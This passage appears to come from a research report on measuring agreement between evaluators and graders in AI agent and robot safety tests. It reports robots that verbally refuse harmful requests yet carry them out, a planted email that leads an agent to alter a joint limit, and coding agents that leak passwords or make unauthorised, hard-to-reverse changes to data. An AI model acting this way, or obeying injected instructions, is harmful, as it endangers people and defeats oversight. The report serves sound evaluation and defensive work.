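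Task failure is also a poor indicator of whether a run was safe. Among ACT's failed runs, 54% were unsafe, compared with 29% of OpenVLA-oft's. The weaker models were more dangerous in this benchmark, although all the results come from simulation and the full breakdown covers only four models.

The last column measures how close a run came to harm and for how long. For each hazard *k*, the software calculates a safety margin at every step, such as the distance to a hot surface minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation. A small positive margin is a warning, and both add to the cost:

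cumulative cost = Σₜ Σₖ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ(*s*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *c*ₖ is a cost that grows as the margin shrinks, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the hazard. The table gives this cost averaged over episodes after normalisation. In one run, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent about 62% of the time in a warning or violation zone. It crossed the limit for distance to obstacles and came close to the heat limit without crossing it.

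Margins are useful for comparing laboratories. If one robot passes 1 mm outside the limit and another 1 mm inside it, the evaluators record opposite verdicts for almost identical behaviour. Comparing the margins would show that the two results nearly agree, and would distinguish this case from one in which the second robot drove its gripper straight into the obstacle.

### One run, three verdicts

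As with software agents, graders can disagree about a robot because they look at different parts of a run. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) asked robots to "put the can on the burner" when the can held compressed air. Suppose a robot warns that the can might explode and advises against this, then picks up the can and carries it to a lit burner. The can slips and comes to rest 4 cm from the flame.

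| Grader | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text grader | The written warning | Refusal |
| Action grader | Commands to grasp the can and release it over the burner | Dangerous |
| Physical-state check | The can's final position beside the flame | Near miss |

The labels follow Failure-First's proposed scheme, in which a run is safe only if all three graders agree that it is. Suppose a second laboratory repeats the run with a better gripper, and the can lands on the burner. Only the physical verdict changes, to "harm". If the two laboratories compared only physical verdicts, they would record a disagreement about safety even though the robot made the same decision both times.

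Sun, Leet and colleagues found that a model's words and actions can differ widely. The models they tested refused 73% of harmful requests when asked for written instructions, but 19% when controlling a simulated arm by commanding the position of its gripper. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but did not refuse in any of its trials on a real robot.

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that a robot attempted a hazardous action in all 15 trials but completed the harm in only 4, because it handled the objects badly in the other 11. Three tasks had completion rates of 60%, 20% and 0%, which fits five trials each. If those were the true rates, two laboratories running identical tests would agree 73% of the time on whether the robot completed the harm, with a kappa of about 0.3, although both would record a dangerous attempt in every trial.

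More capable agents can do more harm even when they are no more willing to carry out dangerous tasks. Sun and Zhang tested coding agents that controlled a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. In some tasks, the scene made an ordinary request dangerous. In others, the user was malicious or the task contained a prompt injection. People graded each run from video and the final state of the scene.

| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | ASR | Implied count |
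|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.2% | 26 of 36 |
| Medium | 75.0% | 27 of 36 |
| High | 94.3% | 33 of 35 |

(The counts follow from the percentages for each type of task. One malicious request is missing at high effort.)

No model refused any task at any setting, so every run without harm was a failed attempt. As effort rose, an evaluator who graded outcomes would have found a 22-point increase in harm, while one who graded decisions would have found no change. Sun and Zhang attribute the increase to greater capability, and the absence of refusals supports this explanation. The evidence for the size of the increase is weaker, because low and medium effort differ by one task and the counts imply about one run per task. If the low-effort and high-effort runs are treated as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between them.

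Physical checks can also miss a successful attack. In one of Sun and Zhang's examples, a planted email leads the agent to cut a joint's permitted rotation from 320 to 40 degrees. They count such an attack as successful once the agent saves the new setting. Nothing in the room has changed at that point, but the arm will be restricted in every later task.

Replacing people with a model that watches the video would add more errors. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 vision-language graders on one benchmark of robot tasks had a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

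### How averages hide severe failures

Two evaluators can agree on a robot's average error but disagree about its worst errors. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studied Alpamayo R1, a driving model that produces a planned path and a written explanation. The study applied eight disturbances, including noise, fog and brightness changes, to 1,996 recorded driving clips, giving 15,968 pairs of clip and disturbance. The model changed its explanation in 5,443 of these pairs. Its path shifted by 21.8 m in those cases and by 4.1 m in the rest, on a measure that combines the displacement at 64 points along the path.

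Priyadershi and Frtunikj divided the 5,443 cases into six bands of severity, whose average shifts ranged from 5.3 m to 124.2 m. About 5% of the cases were in the two worst bands. Heavy noise and excessive brightness had similar average shifts, 23.3 m and 21.0 m, but 7.5% of the heavy-noise cases were in the two worst bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightness cases.

How much noise the model tolerated in a scene was also a weak predictor of how badly it failed there. Judged by average error, the model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping to its lane. Yet 11.8% of the stop-signal cases with a changed explanation were in the two worst bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping.

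The six bands may be less distinct than they seem, because the method fits a mixture of bell curves and can need several to describe one smooth distribution with a long tail. The bands also measure changes in the planned path, and no car crashed. The average is still an inadequate safety measure, because it can hide a few very large shifts. Evaluators could instead compare the bands clip by clip with a weighted kappa, or calculate positive agreement on the clips in the worst bands.

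In some clips the model's explanation changed under almost any disturbance, while in others it never changed. The model kept its explanation under all eight disturbances in 26.5% of clips. That share would have been at most about 4% if the explanation had been equally likely to change in every clip and the disturbances had acted independently. Two evaluators who use slightly different disturbances might therefore still find many of the same fragile clips.

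### Whether simulated and physical runs agree

Researchers usually judge a simulator by whether it gives models the same ranking, or similar success rates, as a real robot. Neither measure shows whether the same scenarios succeed in both settings, but Hickok published enough data to check this. He ran five policies once on each of 45 simulated layouts, then once on each matching layout with a real arm. Four were VLA models, and the fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, that wrote code and used Galaxea 0.5 to grasp objects.

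The five ranked in the same order in both settings, but some individual outcomes differed. The four counts in each row follow from the published success totals and agreement.

| Policy | Succeeded in both | Only in simulation | Only on the robot | Failed in both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 28 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 76% | 0.39 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 19 | 11 | 5 | 10 | 64% | 0.27 |
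| GR00T N1.7 | 8 | 17 | 3 | 17 | 56% | 0.16 |
| π0.5 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 22 | 64% | 0.28 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 34 | 91% | 0.73 |

With 45 layouts, each kappa is uncertain by about ±0.3. MolmoAct2's high raw agreement comes mostly from layouts on which it failed both in simulation and on the robot. Across all five policies, only 69 of the 126 successes in simulation were repeated on the robot.

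Of the 67 disagreements, 57 were successes in simulation and failures on the robot. Random variation would rarely be so one-sided. Hickok points to the lighter bin and to objects that were smaller in simulation than in reality. Software also scored the simulated runs, while a person scored the real ones. One rule defines touching as a force above 0.05 newtons, which a person can't judge by eye.

Differences in overall success explain only part of the disagreement. Galaxea 0.5 succeeded on 30 layouts in simulation and 24 on the robot, so the results had to differ on at least 6 layouts, but they differed on 16. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which Hickok did not measure.

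A larger comparison by Hickok shows the same gap between averages and individual outcomes. He trained one copy of a model on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested each in the setting it was trained for on 906 matched tasks. Average success rates in the two settings correlated at 0.86 across 15 combinations of task and object type, but individual outcomes matched only 66% of the time. When both copies failed at a task that required precise placement, they failed in the same way in 47% of 144 cases, with a kappa of 0.17. The copies were trained on different data and the starting positions were not identical, so this is weaker evidence about simulation than the comparison on 45 layouts.

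Agreement seems to be higher when the robot's movements are fixed in advance. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) took 100 real trajectories from a desk-tidying task and replayed them in simulation, and about 90% ended with the objects placed as they had been in reality. A replay tests the physics but gives the model no chance to react differently to simulated images. The gap between this figure and most of Hickok's may therefore come partly from the models' decisions, though the robots and tasks also differed.

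Simulators can also be too pessimistic. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one model stacked dishes successfully in 100% of real runs but only 34% of simulated ones. Because every real run succeeded, paired real and simulated runs would have matched only 34% of the time. The study still reports a correlation of 0.88 between real and simulated success rates on that task, and no errors in the ranking of models.

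Tests at several laboratories don't yet show how often laboratories agree on the outcome of the same scenario. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and Lee (2025) collected more than 600 pairwise comparisons of seven robot policies at seven academic institutions. They deliberately left tasks and environments unstandardised so that the rankings would cover a wider range of conditions. As a result, the data include no pairs of verdicts from two laboratories on the same scenario.

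### What a safety version would need

All of these comparisons measure capability, and their errors could overstate or understate harm in a safety test. Hickok's simulator would probably overstate harm that requires skill, such as placing a can on a burner, but it could understate harm that comes from clumsiness. In five of its 16 real failures, the language-model agent knocked the light bin, and in three it moved an object that it should have left alone.

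Two safety studies come close to what is missing. Sun, Leet and colleagues ran six models in five harmful scenes, in simulation and on a real robot. With control of the gripper's position, the models refused 19% of simulated trials and 18% of 612 real ones. With control of individual joints, three models refused 31% of simulated trials and 41% of 252 real ones. Comparing these rates can hide differences within a scene. With joint control, GPT-6 Astra refused half of its real trials with a toaster, saying that it couldn't verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool. No robot agent gave that reason in simulation. The grading also differed, because a language model labelled the simulated runs, while the labels for the real runs came from transcripts and video.

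Sun and Zhang repeated five of their tasks on a real robot arm, once each, and GPT-6 Astra caused the harm every time. This confirms their conclusion that the danger is not limited to simulation. However, five harmful outcomes in five runs are still compatible with a true rate of harm as low as 48%.

A proper test would start from matched layouts like Hickok's and run each one several times in simulation and on the robot, to measure how consistent the outcomes are within each setting. The same people would grade both sets of runs, judging the decision, any safety violation and the physical result separately. The test should also include scenarios that looked safe in simulation. In Hickok's data, 10 of the 99 runs that failed in simulation succeeded on the robot. If those successes had been harmful, a team that retested only its simulated successes on the robot would have missed all ten.

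Safe substitutes for dangerous objects can change the model's decision. Asked to stab a baby doll, models refused 69 times before moving the arm, and they based 35 of those refusals on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A laboratory with a less realistic doll might record fewer refusals from the same model, so the substitutes must also match across laboratories.

The testing time is considerable but not prohibitive. One hundred scenarios with five runs each make 500 runs per setting. *JoyAI-Sim* reports speeds of 128 simulated or 40 physical runs an hour, so 500 runs would take about 4 hours in simulation and 12.5 hours on a robot. A slower agent such as Hickok's, which took a median of 197 seconds per real run, would need about 27 hours, plus the time to reset each scene.

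## What to report and decide when evaluators disagree

The right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. If a grader misclassifies refusals, more runs won't fix the error. Clearer grading rules won't remove a disagreement that arises because the agent behaves differently from run to run. Evaluators therefore need to find the cause before they correct a rate, combine their results or tell a developer that a problem is gone.

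### Responding to each cause

Take two evaluators who ran the same 200 scenarios once each and disagree on 60 of them, not counting runs that crashed. They can narrow down the cause in three steps:

1. They label both sets of trajectories with one grader. If they now disagree on only 44 scenarios, grading caused part of the disagreement.
2. Each evaluator repeats its own test and uses the same grader again. If an evaluator's two tests disagree with each other on about 30 scenarios, ordinary variation between runs explains most of what remains.
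3. The second evaluator repeats the test in the first evaluator's set-up. If the disagreement falls to about 30, the set-up accounts for the rest.

If the disagreement stays near 44 after the third step, the evaluators probably tested different things without knowing it. For example, a company may have updated the model between the two tests, or someone may have edited the scenario files. The counts show only roughly how much disagreement each cause produced, because errors can offset each other and chance could move each count by about ten.

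| Cause | Response | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | People check a sample of verdicts, including ones on which the graders agree | A success rate corrected for grading errors |
| Variation between runs | More runs of each scenario | Each scenario's estimated success probability |
| Set-up | No averaging across set-ups | A separate result for each set-up |
| Still unexplained | A comparison of scenario files, model versions and test dates | Both results, with a warning that they may not be comparable |

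Human checks show how often a grader is wrong, and evaluators can use that to correct the attack success rate (ASR). If a grader reports a rate *q*, catches a share *s* of real successes and recognises a share *t* of real failures, the true rate is

*r* = (*q* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Suppose a grader correctly labels 90% of successful attacks and 80% of failed ones, and reports an ASR of 70.4%. The corrected ASR is (0.704 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 72%. The correction is unreliable when few attacks succeed. If the same grader reports 21.4%, the corrected ASR is 2%. But if it correctly labels only 79% of failed attacks, the corrected ASR is 0.6%, and at 78% it is negative. No realistic number of human checks can measure *t*, the share of failed attacks labelled correctly, that precisely. For a well-defended agent, it is therefore better to have people read every run that the grader labels a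 success, along with a sample of the rest.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. It starts with the grader's rate for all runs and adds the average difference between human and grader labels on a random sample. If the grader reports 70% on 1,000 runs, and in a sample of 100 it finds 71 successes where people find 74, the corrected rate is 73%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) suggests this technique in its guidance for outside evaluators. (The network consists of nine countries and the European Union.)

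Neither correction identifies which individual verdicts are wrong, so a developer who wants a list of working attacks still needs someone to settle the disputed cases.

When evaluators disagree because results vary between runs, they can pool their results, provided that their graders and set-ups match. If an attack succeeded in one of the first evaluator's five runs and three of the second's, it succeeded in 4 of 10 overall. "Works about 40% of the time" describes the attack better than "success" or "failure", though with only ten runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

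A regression can also estimate several sources of variation at once. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, used generalized linear mixed models to analyse 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks. The method separates the sources of variation and estimates how difficult each question is. An analyst with repeated runs from two evaluators could add a term for the evaluator, to show whether one finds more successes overall, and a term for each combination of evaluator and scenario, to show whether they find successes in different scenarios.

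A report should give results for different set-ups separately. If an attack works in 8 of 10 runs when the agent can browse the web and 1 of 10 when it can't, the average of 45% describes neither agent. With separate results, a deployer can look up the set-up closest to its own.

### Which decisions can tolerate disagreement

A comparison of average risk can be reliable even when evaluators disagree on individual scenarios. Suppose two evaluators test a defence, and the ASR falls from 72% to 20% for one and from 72% to 24% for the other. If their lists of successful attacks differ because of random variation, most of that variation cancels out in the averages, and both results support using the defence. Grading errors distort the comparison more. With the grader described above, a true fall of 52 points would be measured as 36, because the errors multiply any difference by *s* + *t* − 1,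 here 0.7. The defence would still look helpful, but less helpful than it is. This calculation assumes that the grader's error rates are the same with and without the defence, which might not be true if the defence changes how the agent words its refusals.

A claim that a developer has fixed a weakness needs much more evidence. Suppose an attack succeeded in 6 of 10 runs before a patch and in none of 10 afterwards. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.01, so the patch very probably helped. But ten failures in a row are still compatible with an attack that works a quarter of the time. To show that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 runs without a success. If another evaluator had found the attack in a different set-up, the developer would have to test the patch in that set-up as well.

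Agreement that a use case is safe can be misleading too. Suppose a bank cares about 12 attacks, each of which works 10% of the time. An evaluator who tries each attack once has a 28% chance of seeing no successes, and two evaluators have an 8% chance of both seeing none and wrongly agreeing that the agent is safe. Ten runs of each attack would almost certainly produce at least one success. If one evaluator records a success and the other doesn't, the bank should treat the attack as real until someone finds an error in the grading or the scenario.

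### Combined coverage

If two evaluators each break 72 of 100 scenarios and have 52 successes in common, together they have broken 72 + 72 − 52 = 92 scenarios. Their kappa is close to zero, but their tests are more useful to a developer looking for weaknesses than those of two evaluators who also break 72 each but have 66 in common, and so break 78 together.

If every attack worked 72% of the time, one evaluator who ran the test twice would also expect to break about 92 scenarios, and a third run would bring the total to about 98. The combined total of 92 therefore isn't evidence that the second evaluator had better ideas. Because combined totals grow with each test, they can't be used to compare an agent that three organisations tested with an agent that only one did. They also include the false alarms from each test. Of the 92 successes, 40 rest on a single verdict, and people should check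 those first.

Open-ended red-teaming has no fixed list of scenarios, so nobody can count the weaknesses that both teams missed, but the overlap between their findings gives some idea of the number. Suppose two teams each find 20 weaknesses, 5 of them the same. The second team found a quarter of the weaknesses the first team found. If it also found a quarter of all weaknesses, there are about 80 in total. The teams have found 35 between them, so about 45 remain.

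This is the capture-recapture method that ecologists use to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch have marks. If the teams find *n*₁ and *n*₂ weaknesses and share *m*, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

With only five shared weaknesses, the estimate is imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 72, with a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 135.

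That interval assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Both assumptions usually fail in ways that make the estimate too low. Suppose an agent has 30 easy weaknesses, each of which a team finds 40% of the time, and 320 obscure ones, each found 2.5% of the time. Each team would expect to find 12 easy weaknesses and 8 obscure ones, 20 in all. About five would be shared, nearly all of them easy. The formula would again estimate 80 weaknesses, although the agent has 350.

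Shared methods have a similar effect. Suppose both teams began with the same published list of attacks, and all five shared findings came from it. Each team's other 15 findings would then have no overlap with the other team's, so they could not be used to set an upper limit on the total.

Some mistakes push the estimate up instead. Teams that divide the work, so that one attacks through email and the other through web pages, will rarely find the same weakness even if few exist, and false alarms rarely match. The estimate also depends on what the teams count as the same weakness. If both persuade a shopping agent to buy a gun for a child but use different wording, counting by goal gives one shared weakness and counting by wording gives none. If the teams worked independently, checked their findings and agreed on how to match them, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. A low overlap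 is a good reason to keep looking, and even a high overlap is only weak evidence that few weaknesses remain.

### Panels of graders

A common remedy for unreliable grading is to use several language models. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 records of coding agents, on a scale from 1 to 10. A language model had inserted the failures, such as leaked passwords or unauthorised deletions, into real coding sessions. Averaging ratings from different models consistently worked better than using repeated ratings from one model, because repetition reduces a model's random errors but not its consistent biases. Some GPT models tended to give high scores, while Claude models often identified a violation but discounted it.

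Models from the same company make a less useful panel. Apollo Research found that the errors of some pairs of Claude models had a correlation of up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had one of 0.76. For *m* graders whose errors have the same variance and a correlation of *ρ*, averaging multiplies the variance by

[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*

Two graders with a correlation of 0.78 therefore reduce the typical error by only 6%, compared with 29% if their errors were unrelated.

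Panels did only slightly better than a good single grader. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, compared with 0.91 for the best pair and 0.92 for the best three. The average error fell from 0.90 points on the scale to 0.85 for the pair and 0.82 for the three. These gains are upper limits, because the team picked the best panels using the same data it measured them on. The reference scores also came from several language models. People agreed with these scores in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but a panel could still score well by making the same mistakes as those models.

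Averaging can also remove a correct warning. In one record, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to real data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 and Opus 4.8 5, for an average of 6. If every score of 7 or more triggered a review, only GPT-5.5's score would have triggered one, and the average would not have. In another record, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public. The reference severity was 2, and the same three models gave 7, 1 and 3. The average of 3.7 corrected GPT-5.5's false alarm.

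A safety evaluator can use the average of the graders' scores to estimate overall severity and also send any run that at least one grader flags to a person for review. This takes a lot of review time if one grader flags nearly everything, so it works only after the evaluator has measured each grader's false-alarm rate.

Panels don't always help. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram in which three language models together had a kappa of 0.43 with human labels, while GPT-4o mini alone had 0.57. Two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other. The severity study of AgentDojo runs discussed earlier also found that models from three companies can all miss the same kind of harm.

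### Disclosing the grader's accuracy

Failure-First recommends that safety tests use more than one grader, report results by scenario and disclose grader accuracy. Under its proposed disclosure standard, evaluators would state the grader's exact version, who made it and how, its known weaknesses, any conflict of interest and what happens to old results when the grader changes. Failure-First would have evaluators check at least 50 runs against human labels. It would bar graders with less than 50% accuracy from compliance tests and mark those below 70% as "uncalibrated".

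Most of these fields take little effort to fill in and would let readers answer questions they now can't. The conflict-of-interest field is useful because a company's model may grade that company's products or its competitors'. The case for the accuracy limits is weaker. If a grader is right on 35 of 50 runs, its true accuracy could be from 56% to 81%, so the sample can't show whether it is above or below the 70% limit.

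Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure when few attacks succeed. If 2% of attacks work, a grader that labels every run a failed attack is 98% accurate but detects none of the successes. Evaluators should instead report the share of real successes that the grader catches and the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. A random sample of 50 runs would contain about one success at that rate, so evaluators would have to add known successes to measure the share that the grader catches.

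### Publishing results without spoiling the test

Scenario-level results let others check agreement, but if evaluators publish the scenarios themselves, developers may train models on them. Publishing working attacks also helps attackers until the developer has fixed the vulnerabilities. Evaluators can reduce both risks by publishing each scenario's verdict under a coded identifier and sharing the attacks privately with the developer and the second evaluator.

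Test authors can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a NIST draft recommends this to check whether a model has seen the test during training. A canary can reveal exposure but cannot prevent it, and it fails if someone removes the string before training.

Holding back a random half of the scenarios gives stronger evidence. Suppose 72% of attacks succeed in each half of a 200-scenario test. The evaluators publish one half, and against the developer's next model, 30% of the published attacks and 60% of the private ones succeed. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance. Of the 42-point drop in the success rate of published attacks, about 12 points reflect a general improvement in safety, and the other 30 apply only to those attacks. The developer may have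 done nothing wrong, since it should fix known weaknesses, but the published half no longer represents the agent's other weaknesses.

Another option is central testing on secret data. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't access, as MeriTalk reported in *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Its first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not attacks on agents. Such a programme protects the test but produces only one evaluator's verdicts, so measuring agreement would require giving a second evaluator access to the same secret data.

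### How much agreement is enough

Caban sets minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that rise with the stakes.

| Purpose of the scores | Minimum alpha | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring what an agent can do | 0.67 | Krippendorff's own guidance |
| Scoring safety, bias or risk | 0.70 | Caban's proposal |
| Deciding on release, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 | Caban's proposal |

By Caban's account, the last two are proposals that no standards body has set. The 0.80 limit has some precedent, because Krippendorff treats it as the level for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the lowest for tentative ones. Caban also proposes 0.70 for simulated users, where he calls it "a round-number convention". In his own survey, the alpha for whether papers had used agreement statistics correctly was 0.55, below the lowest of the three limits.

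Applying the limits also requires more precision than most tests have. Suppose two evaluators each report a 72% ASR on 100 scenarios, with a kappa of 0.80. (Kappa and alpha are nearly equal for two complete sets of verdicts.) The 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.93, which includes all three limits. A result just above a limit is therefore weak evidence that the true agreement is above it.

A fixed minimum for kappa is also harder to meet when the agent is safer. In an earlier example, the kappa between two graders fell from 0.78 to 0.42 only because fewer attacks succeeded. The same graders would meet the minimum on a vulnerable agent and miss it on a robust one. Missing it is a useful warning that their lists of successful attacks are unreliable, but it isn't a reason to replace the graders with others that have the same error rates.

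Caban intended the limits for graders. They make less sense for two evaluators who each run the agent, because the agent's own variation can keep agreement below 0.70 even with perfect grading. Two runs of SkillSafetyBench by the same team had a kappa of at most 0.59. Caban advises people who can't reach a limit to conclude that they haven't defined clearly enough what they are measuring, rather than lower the limit. That advice suits graders who read the same trajectory differently, but no definition will make a variable agent produce the same outcome every time. For independent tests, each evaluator's self-agreement is a better standard than any fixed number.

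A minimum agreement level is most useful for deciding when further checks are needed. An organisation could decide in advance that if agreement between graders is below 0.80, it will require human checks before releasing an agent. It should not treat a result above 0.80 as proof of accuracy, because two graders that make the same mistakes can agree perfectly.

### What official guidance asks for

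The International Network's guidance comes closest to the practices in this section. It recommends that evaluators run each item several times, state how they combine the results, report uncertainty and keep full logs, including the grader's. It also recommends checking language-model graders against human judgments on a representative sample. It says only that evaluators "may also consider" measuring agreement between graders. The guidance does not cover red-teaming or tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

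It also tells evaluators to check that their results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. Two tests that each had an ASR of 72% would pass this check even if they shared only 44 successes.

NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and adoption as voluntary, so DCOD's headline that NIST is imposing standards is wrong. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent NIST their findings on agent reliability, which they described as directly relevant to the draft.

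NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a second draft announced in August, gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of AI systems, including agents. It stresses that they can adapt the method to their needs, and its summary does not require repeatability or agreement. Tests that each organisation designs for itself would be harder to compare scenario by scenario. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a third draft from November, is instead about uplift, meaning how much AI increases what people can do.

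The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for the companies that sign it. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. Two tests with the same attack success rate but different successful attacks would meet the reproducibility requirement if it applies only to the rate, but not if it applies to the outcome of each scenario.

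These documents don't contradict Failure-First's claim that no framework, standard or regulation requires multiple graders, scenario-level reporting or disclosure of grader accuracy. The guidance from NIST and the network is voluntary, and the EU code requires reproducibility, which is not the same as any of the three practices. But the claim gives the impression that official guidance covers less than it now does, since the network tells evaluators to validate their graders and keep the grader's logs. Failure-First also cites the EU AI Act's testing duties for high-risk systems as applying from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

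Voluntary commitments by developers could make agreement easier to measure. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator who can read the developer's trajectories could re-grade them to find grading errors, but would also have to rerun the scenarios to find out whether the same attacks succeed again.

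### A reporting table

The table lists what two evaluators would need to publish for a reader to judge how much they agree and why. If an attack is too dangerous to release, they can publish a coded identifier instead of its text.

| Field | Purpose | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Shows whether both evaluators ran the same test | Identifier and hash of each scenario and environment; reasons for any omissions |
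| Target model and set-up | Lets others repeat the test | Model version, provider, dates, agent software, prompts, tools, sampling settings and safeguards; for robots, starting positions and tolerances |
| Definition of success | Separates different rules from different behaviour | The exact rule, including partial compliance and refusal of the whole task |
| Runs | Shows how stable each outcome is | Successes and total runs for each scenario; the rule for combining them |
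| Unfinished runs | Prevents crashes from passing as safe behaviour | Number, causes and effect on the ASR |
| Grader | Lets readers correct the ASR | Version and instructions; share of successes caught; false-alarm rate; size of the human-checked sample; any link to the target model's developer |
| Verdicts | Lets readers calculate any agreement statistic | One row per run with each evaluator's verdict, or at least the four counts of shared and unshared outcomes |
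| Agreement | Shows whether the evaluators found the same weaknesses | Raw agreement, kappa and positive agreement with intervals; each evaluator's self-agreement |
| Cause of disagreement | Determines the response | Number of disagreements before and after using one grader, and after using one set-up |
| Combined findings | Shows what a developer has to fix | Scenarios that either evaluator broke; for open-ended tests, the overlap and the rule for matching findings |
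| Private scenarios | Reveals training on the published ones | Number held back and the ASR on them |
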